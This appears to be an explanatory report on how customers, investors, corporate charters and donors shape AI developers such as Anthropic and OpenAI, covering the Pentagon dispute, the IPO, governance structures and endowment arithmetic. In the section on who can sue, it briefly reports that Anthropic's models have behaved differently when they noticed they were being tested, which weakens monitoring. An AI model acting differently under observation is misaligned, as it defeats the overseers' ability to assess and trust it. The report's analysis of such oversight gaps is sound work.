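Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to a Reuters report cited by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) puts each customer's share at 12%, or about $550 million. Losing one of them would have cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing 2.3 million subscribers paying $20 a month for a year.

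The prospectus doesn't name the two customers. QbitAI says some investors had guessed Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two programming tools that also offer models from Anthropic's rivals. If the guess was right, either company could have sent much of its work to those rivals without its users learning a new product. VentureBeat made this point when OpenAI launched GPT-5 at a low price.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one buyer. Its amended prospectus, which added third-quarter accounts, shows that no customer accounts for more than 10% of revenue. The number of customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

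Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending with little or no notice, but they are harder to lose once they have built the model into their work. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but argues that the difficulty of switching suppliers lasts longer, because companies have connected Claude Code to the systems that test and release their software. It also describes Anthropic's reliance on coding as a risk.

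Anthropic is trying to get large customers to sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in return for cheaper tokens. Such contracts bring back part of the incentive of a subscription. If a customer commits to $10 million and uses only $7 million worth, Anthropic keeps the full $10 million and saves the cost of serving the rest. It therefore has less reason to encourage use until the customer reaches the minimum, but more reason to keep the customer satisfied until the contract is up for renewal.

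### The business that pays and the person in the chat

When a business builds a chatbot on Claude or GPT, the business pays the developer, but its customers or employees use the chatbot. The interests of the business and these users can conflict. A phone company may want its chatbot to talk people out of cancelling, while a customer wants to cancel in two minutes. The customer pays the developer nothing, and the developer earns more from a longer conversation.

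Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for these cases. Anthropic calls the business an "operator". Its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, tells Claude to treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer and to follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. A bank, for example, might tell Claude not to discuss investments. But an operator may not turn Claude against the people it is talking to. Claude should still tell them what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should also direct them to emergency services if a life is at risk, and admit to being an AI if they sincerely ask.

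OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business, then the user's requests. A user can't override the business's restrictions, and neither can override the rules that OpenAI puts at the top.

Under Anthropic's rules, the phone company could tell Claude to offer a discount before explaining how to cancel, but it couldn't tell Claude to claim that cancelling was impossible. Many cases fall between the two, such as a chatbot that makes a fourth offer or describes only the drawbacks of leaving.

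Both companies have a commercial reason to protect users, because a scandal at one client could put off others. But they also have a reason to be lenient with clients, because a business that finds one model too restrictive can buy another. Written rules don't guarantee how a model will behave, as Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiments showed.

### The Pentagon's demand

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to the limits Anthropic set on Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The department used Claude for uses including intelligence analysis and simulations, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks (Amodei,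 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

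The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. Amodei also said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

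President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the formal designation applied only to their use of Claude in contracts with the department.

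### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that officials had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model and had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to the Associated Press' *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (2026). She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's broader order to contractors.

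On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the department could reasonably worry that Claude would fail when needed. It rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions.

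The department can reasonably argue that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out. But it could have protected itself by ending the contract and buying another model. The court dispute is over whether it could also stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

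### What other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. It argues that its safeguards are stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, and cleared OpenAI staff are involved.

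The contract nevertheless allows "all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits. On 2 March, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof that the limits would hold. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's account of the surveillance protections "misleading at best".

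OpenAI said it wanted to support the armed forces and calm the dispute. It asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. It also gained a customer that its main rival had just lost. Anthropic's refusal may have helped it recruit staff and win customers who shared its concerns. Such gains do not show that either company's stated reasons were false.

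Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly includes limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models and requires Google to adjust safety settings on request (Built In, *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with six more companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, 2026). Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic.

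### What it costs to refuse

The contract was small. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4% of Anthropic's run rate in February. The government's response put much more at risk. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company suing over a loss has reason to estimate it high, and outsiders can't check the figure. The prospectus also warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

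Anthropic could absorb this because it had thousands of other large customers and its revenue was growing very fast. A developer that relied on one government for most of its income, as a customer or a funder, would have found it much harder to refuse. A government that dislikes a developer's terms can stop buying, as any private customer can, and can also try to keep other customers away.

Anthropic's refusal kept its limits on Claude in place, but the Pentagon could turn to other companies' models within days. Only a law could impose the same limits on every company's models, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that Congress was far from passing one.

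## What investors expect and how corporate charters limit them

Customers pay a developer for work its models can already do, while investors provide money in advance and hope for profits years later. Investors' expectations can therefore affect a company's decisions before it has anything to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual legal structures to limit investors' influence.

### The profit a valuation implies

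In May 2026 investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). If a company's profits never grow, the profit that justifies its valuation is easy to work out:

**yearly profit = valuation × required return**

An investor who wants a 10% annual return needs Anthropic to earn about $97 billion a year in profit. That is more than its revenue, which was running at $67.8 billion a year in the third quarter. At a 25% profit margin, it would need $386 billion in annual revenue, almost six times as much.

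Investors expect profits to grow, so they need less profit at first. If profits grew 5% a year forever, $48 billion in the first year would be enough. A delay raises the amount needed, so if Anthropic made no profit for five years and a steady profit after that, it would have to make $155 billion a year.

Anthropic's valuation rose to $1.5 trillion in November, when it sold shares to the public at $83 each (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*). The same calculation now gives $150 billion a year without growth, or $75 billion in the first year with 5% growth.

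Shareholders can't demand these profits, but they can sell their shares. If the price falls, the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. To raise $10 billion, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to sell 0.67% of itself, while one worth half as much has to sell 1.33%. A lower price also makes employees and founders who own shares poorer. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. At the offer price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, although the founders have pledged to give away 80% of that.

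### Computing bills that come due anyway

Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $900 billion add to the pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, as of the company's final prospectus, $70.7 billion was due in the twelve months after September. Payments due before 2031 average around $105 billion a year. Anthropic can keep paying that much only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending.

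Anthropic owes the money it has committed to spend whether or not it releases a new model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Ninety days of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year come to about $17 billion.

The company could afford a short delay. It had $131 billion on hand in October, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. It also has customers waiting for computing capacity, so it could use the chips to run its existing models in the meantime. The greater harm from a short delay would be losing customers to a rival with a better model. A delay of several years would be much harder to survive, because the company's bills would keep growing while its revenue might not.

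### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of Anthropic's largest investors also sell it computing power. According to Zinner's reading of the prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the November sales and Google owned 13.4%, not counting extra shares that the banks could sell. Each stake was worth more than $200 billion at the offer price. Google bought more shares in November in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public one. The other buyers in the private sale were Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

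| Investor | What it sells to Anthropic | What else it can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Computing capacity | Cloud customers who want Claude |
| Google | Computing capacity, under commitments of at least $121.3 billion | Cloud customers who want Claude; it also profits if its own Gemini wins |
| Microsoft | Computing capacity | Claude models for its programming tool, GitHub Copilot, and less dependence on OpenAI |

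Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion, and the developer spends all of it on the supplier's chips. If the supplier makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it gets $4 billion back and still owns the shares. It can therefore profit from an expansion that loses money for other shareholders. It also has less reason to want the developer to find cheaper ways to run its models. But it needs the developer to stay in business, or its shares in the developer will be worthless and the developer will leave later bills unpaid.

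Broadcom has an even closer relationship with Anthropic. It supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay the rent on it, and in November bought about $1 billion of shares.

These deals can also make new investment look larger than it is. Google paid Anthropic about $10 billion in the private sale, but that reduced the financing Google had already promised from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards an earlier promise. Anthropic received this $12.5 billion sooner and with fewer conditions, but it had already been promised the money.

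When an AI developer's valuation rises, its investors can report higher profits. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a post by a share-trading platform, cites a Fortune report that about half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from marking up their Anthropic stakes. Amazon and Google would have to report losses if the price of those stakes fell far enough.

OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, which owned about 27% of the company after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

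Amazon, Google and the November buyers hold a class of Anthropic shares with no general vote, so they can't use their stakes to elect directors. Their contracts still give them some power, for example over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that having this power doesn't mean any of them has used it to pressure the company.

### The two stock listings

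AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November. Anthropic still listed two weeks later and priced its shares above the expected range. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). On 4 December they rose 11% to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

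These price swings did not reduce Anthropic's cash, because it had already sold the shares, but they changed the profit its new owners were counting on. To give them a 10% return with no growth, Anthropic would have to earn about $137 billion a year at the lowest price and $166 billion at the 4 December price.

OpenAI has not listed its shares. By June it was considering waiting until 2027 because technology shares were volatile (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026)). Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March, but Sam Altman wanted $1 trillion, according to a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *AI独角兽IPO盛宴按下暂停键* (2026). His advisers reportedly told him he could either wait or accept a lower valuation in 2026. The drop in SpaceX's shares, from a peak of $225 to $108 by the end of July, was another reason for caution. The autumn fall in share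 prices can't have caused OpenAI's delay, which began months earlier, but it probably made waiting look wiser.

### What directors owe to shareholders

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The directors must also consider the people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)).

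The difference between an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation matters most when doing good costs money. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a Delaware court ruled in July 2026 that directors of an ordinary company must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while those of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' interests with those of others. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) cites the case in an article on Anthropic's listing.

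Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's 2022 offer just because they thought he would be bad for public debate, since he had offered far more than the company was worth. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that concern against the price (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires it. Directors have to balance the two, but no one has specified how much weight each should get. A board could release a risky model to fund research into safer ones and argue that it had balanced safety and profit.

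Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's legal form. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that it might lead some of them to pay less, but the shares then sold for more than expected. Perhaps investors trust the directors to make money anyway.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic adds two other safeguards, a trust that chooses directors and a special share for its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of which is empty, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The four current trustees are a charity executive, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves.

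The founders' share, called Class F, carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no right to profits. Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more shares. Ordinary shareholders, including members of the public, divide the other 49.9%, so the founders, when they agree, can outvote them. If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the ordinary shareholders' vote. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

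| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the seven directors | The trust | Nobody |
| Three more directors | Shareholders, so in practice the founders | The public, if the founders are deadlocked |
| The seventh director | The trust | A board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent |
| General shareholder votes | The founders | Employees, on a few protected matters |
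| Whether a model is safe enough to release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and in some cases the trust |

Anthropic says that the trust chooses a majority of the board, but that depends on the seventh director. Suppose the trustees want to stop a release and the founders want to go ahead. The trustees can replace three directors at once, but the founders' three stay, and the trustees need the committee's consent to remove or replace the seventh. If the seventh sides with the founders, the trustees lose four to three. The founders also need the seventh director's vote to win.

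Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The trust will matter more once enough founders have left for their share to lapse.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their clearest power over a release comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which Sharma describes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. But both the board and the trust must approve their case if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same risk, which is the excuse a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use.

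### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, in which the foundation holds a 26% stake. The foundation can appoint and remove every director under an agreement with California's attorney general (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). On paper, that gives it more power than Anthropic's trust has.

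The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring, because they oversee charities' assets. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

- The foundation keeps its power over the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
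- At least two of the foundation's directors, including the head of that committee, must stay off the company's board.

The safety condition is stricter than the general rule for public benefit corporations because it requires directors to ignore profit rather than balance it against other interests. OpenAI can still argue about what counts as a safety question. For instance, a decision to make ChatGPT more flattering could be about safety or just about tone.

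The larger weakness is that most of the same people could end up representing both the foundation and the company. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

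The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial conflict that Anthropic's trustees don't face. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $222 billion at the March valuation, so if stopping a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would have about $22 billion less to give away.

Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after getting advice from an internal group. If the foundation's committee disagrees, it has to intervene.

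### Who can sue

Delaware law allows a shareholder of a listed public benefit corporation to sue over how directors balance their duties if the shareholder owns at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds would qualify. Winning would be harder, because courts accept a balance if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, unless no sensible person would have approved it.

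People who own no shares can't sue to enforce a company's public purpose, even if the company's conduct harms them. Enforcement therefore depends on shareholders, who have the most to lose when the company gives up profit for that purpose.

Enforcing Anthropic's trust agreement is much harder for outsiders. An investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them until the case ends, according to Sharma. Amazon's and Google's shares don't count because they have no votes. At the offer price, 10% of the remaining shares would cost about $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement without meeting this test, but they are the parties most likely to have broken it.

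A public official can enforce OpenAI's agreement with California without owning shares. But the official first has to find out that something is wrong, and a private company publishes little. Anthropic must now report its finances every quarter and disclose important risks. Neither company has to publish much about its public purpose, because Delaware law requires only a report to shareholders every two years and does not require an outside audit.

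Gadinis thinks monitoring is the weak point at Anthropic. The company warns that its models have behaved differently when they noticed they were being tested, and that it doesn't monitor every use of them. Trustees who rely on the company's reports may not know when to intervene.

### Whether anyone has blocked a profitable decision

There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee stopping a release or winning a dispute over money. They may still have influence, because managers may drop a plan that they expect either body to reject.

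The closest thing to a test of these limits came in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to fire him, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so the episode didn't test whether directors could block a dangerous product. It showed that directors can lose control of a company if its staff and investors are ready to walk away. The 2025 conditions gave the foundation clearer powers, but OpenAI still needs its staff and investors.

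Companies have turned down money without any board forcing them to. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and in the letter that opens its prospectus the founders say they held back their most capable model until they had built safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." Gadinis credits the company with explaining that decision clearly. The founders don't say how much revenue they lost, and caution may also help Anthropic sell to banks and drug companies. Managers chose restraint in both cases. The founders' voting control protects that choice from other shareholders, but it would equally protect a decision not to hold back.

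### Slowing down alone

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe, as Nolan reports. Such warnings protect a company from later claims by investors that it hid the dangers. They also make it easier for Anthropic to hold back a model, because shareholders were told that it might do so.

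Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, at least $8.5 trillion of the loss would fall on other people. Its investors may therefore be willing to let it take risks that everyone else would want it to avoid.

Even so, Anthropic doesn't plan to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will let evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will adopt the other measures for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does. Rijo reports that in November Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in progress. Reaching that point could trigger extra safety rules.

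The case for carrying on is that profit pays for safety research and gives a careful company influence over the rest. If Anthropic stopped, its customers would move to rivals that might take less care, and it would have less money to study the most capable models. Some evidence supports the claim about influence. In 2023, Anthropic published the first policy tying safety tests to a model's capabilities, and two rivals adopted similar ones within months. It has also put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit.

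The objection to this argument is that every developer can make it, and then none of them slows down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether companies will weaken their safeguards as Chinese open models, which refuse fewer requests, become stronger competitors. A company's customers can still leave for a competitor even if its charter determines who runs it.

Other developers copied Anthropic's safety policy when doing so required little sacrifice. But when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours and Google did within two months. This suggests that a careful company can spread precautions by example if they require little sacrifice, but that more demanding precautions need a rule that applies to its competitors too.

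## Developers funded by donations and endowments

A developer funded by donations would owe nothing to shareholders and could operate without customers. OpenAI was initially funded this way. Such a developer's independence depends partly on whether donors give year by year or set up an endowment, a fund invested so that its returns pay for an organisation's work indefinitely.

A donor who gives every year can stop, so the organisation has to keep that donor satisfied. It may do this through good work, or through impressive demonstrations and favours. Once a donor has paid into an endowment, the managers can ignore what the donor later thinks unless the gift came with conditions. The organisation then loses its income only if the managers overspend or invest badly, so they have a reason to protect the fund and the organisation even when this makes the work worse.

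American universities have shown this tendency. Jeffrey Brown and colleagues found in a 2014 paper that after investment losses, universities cut payments from their endowments by more than their own rules required, but they did not make matching increases after gains.

Neither kind of donation rewards a developer for selling ads or using extra tokens, but each user adds to the developer's costs. Answering one question a day from each of a billion people would cost $7.3 billion a year at the inference cost assumed earlier. A donor-funded developer would have to raise that money, ration free use or start charging.

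### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

In 2015 Sam Altman asked Elon Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That December, OpenAI announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. They included Musk, Altman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel (*Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015)).

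Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk called for a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others didn't give, according to an email OpenAI (2024) quotes in a post about its dispute with him. OpenAI received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, or 13% of the pledge. It reported that total to a federal court, citing its tax filings (OpenAI, 2025).

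Elon Musk gave about $38 million of OpenAI's donated funding. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling in his lawsuit against OpenAI, lists payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders could see that computing would cost far more than they had expected. OpenAI (2024) published a July 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, proposed going from 600 specialised chips to 5,000. The hardware would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, which donors could just about afford. But he thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) might need nearly $10 billion of hardware.

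The same email called for OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI had no investors or paying customers then, so pressure from them can't explain why it wanted to be ahead. Donations freed it from the pressure to make a profit, but it was still competing with Google.

### When the largest donor stopped paying

Over the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman objected that these terms could give one person absolute control over a very powerful technology. Musk replied within minutes that he would no longer fund OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay".

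Musk stopped making quarterly payments but kept paying the rent, and Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. Brockman's notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk complaining that he had supplied 70% of the cash while other people named on the website had given nothing. His share over the full five years was under 30%, but in 2017 OpenAI had little other funding.

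The notes also show how the need for gifts affected the work. Brockman hoped that fundraising would be much easier after two demonstrations, a robot hand and a team of programs that could play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI also alleges that Musk asked it in early 2017 to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, and that four of its people spent significant time on this. OpenAI made this allegation while Musk was suing it, but a charity would find it hard to refuse its main donor such a favour.

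Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need up to $150 million for 2018. Altman testified that the target was $100 million and that OpenAI raised just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

### The move to capped returns

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the wealthy people he was meeting had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. A donor gets no money back, but a $10 million investment with returns capped at 100 times could return $1 billion.

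In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any further profit would go to the non-profit, according to Fortune (2019). In July, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, more than seven times what all of OpenAI's donors gave in five years. In return, it could receive up to $20 billion in profits.

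According to the court order, investors and employees could receive more than $250 billion in total before the non-profit got its share. A cap this high does little to change investors' incentives, because until profits came near that figure, a capped investor would gain from extra profit just as an ordinary shareholder would.

The new money also changed what OpenAI did with its research. Microsoft received an exclusive licence to sell one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not release it openly. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could become closed and for-profit.

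### Musk's account and OpenAI's

Musk says he donated to OpenAI on the condition that it remain a non-profit and share its technology openly. He accuses Altman and Brockman of reassuring him that it would remain a non-profit while planning the opposite. In September 2017, Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Six weeks later, Brockman wrote privately that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation, and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

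OpenAI replies that Musk had agreed a for-profit was the next step and had registered one that September. It says that he left because he couldn't control OpenAI, and that his gifts carried no conditions. It interprets Brockman's notes as worries about accepting Musk's terms and then breaking them, and says it never accepted those terms.

The documents support part of each account. Musk was willing to have a for-profit, at least one he controlled. Brockman wanted a for-profit while Musk was being told that the non-profit would continue. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)), so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI had misled Musk as a donor.

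Both sides agree that OpenAI needed far more money than it had. Musk told the others in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI is only one case, and a quarrel with its main donor made the shortage worse, but even the full $1 billion would have covered only a tenth of the hardware that Sutskever had in mind.

### How large an endowment would have to be

The size of a permanent fund follows from what the developer spends:

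**endowment = yearly spending ÷ payout rate**

Endowments usually pay out 4 to 5% a year, because a fund that earns 7% while prices rise 2% can spend 5% and keep its value after inflation. By one estimate, a European frontier developer would need €10 billion to €12 billion a year. An endowment would have to hold €200 billion to €240 billion to provide that at a 5% payout, or €250 billion to €300 billion at 4%.

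| Fund | Size | Yearly income at 4 to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fund for Science and Technology, the main backer of the Allen Institute for AI | $3.1 billion | $0.12–0.16 billion |
| Harvard University's endowment, mid-2025 | $57 billion | $2.3–2.8 billion |
| Gates Foundation, end of 2024 | $77 billion | $3.1–3.9 billion |
| Novo Holdings, which invests for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, end of 2024 | €142 billion | €5.7–7.1 billion |
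| Endowment for the European developer | €200–300 billion | €10–12 billion |

Even the largest of these charitable funds would be too small, and all of them already have other work to pay for. Novo's fund also shows the risk of keeping so much wealth in one company, since shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk lost almost half their value in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's $222 billion stake carries the same risk because it consists of shares in OpenAI, though it looks large enough to fund the European developer.

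The calculation also assumes that costs rise no faster than other prices. Otherwise, the payout rate must be the return minus the yearly growth in spending. With a 7% return and costs growing 5% a year, the fund can pay out only 2% at first, so €10 billion of spending needs a €500 billion endowment. No fund can last forever if costs grow at least as fast as its return. Covering Anthropic's computing commitments of about $105 billion a year would take a $2.1 trillion endowment at a 5% payout, more than the company was worth when it listed.

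Donors could instead pay for a limited period. Providing €10 billion a year for ten years, adjusted for inflation, would take a fund of about €77 billion if it earned 5% above inflation. The Gates Foundation plans to spend all its money and close by 2045. An end date gives a fund's managers less reason to hoard money, but a developer approaching that date might look for investors, as OpenAI did when donations ran short.

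### What philanthropy pays for now

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) spent $145 million in 2024 and had assets of $139 million, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic spent as much every three days on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. Ai2's assets would cover less than a year of its spending, so it depends on continuing gifts even though its founder was very rich.

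Ai2 has used its funding to release more than 300 models and other research products, which people have downloaded more than 33 million times, according to GeekWire. Its latest releases include the model, code and data for a research agent with 4 billion parameters (Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, 2026). Commercial developers rarely release all three. Outsiders need such releases to find out where in training a behaviour comes from, as Yang and colleagues did with sycophancy.

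People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire in March 2026 that Ai2's main donor, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing general yearly funding with grants for particular proposals. They said it would favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that its own plans were still in development. The fund's choice is understandable, since a 5% payout would barely cover Ai2's budget.

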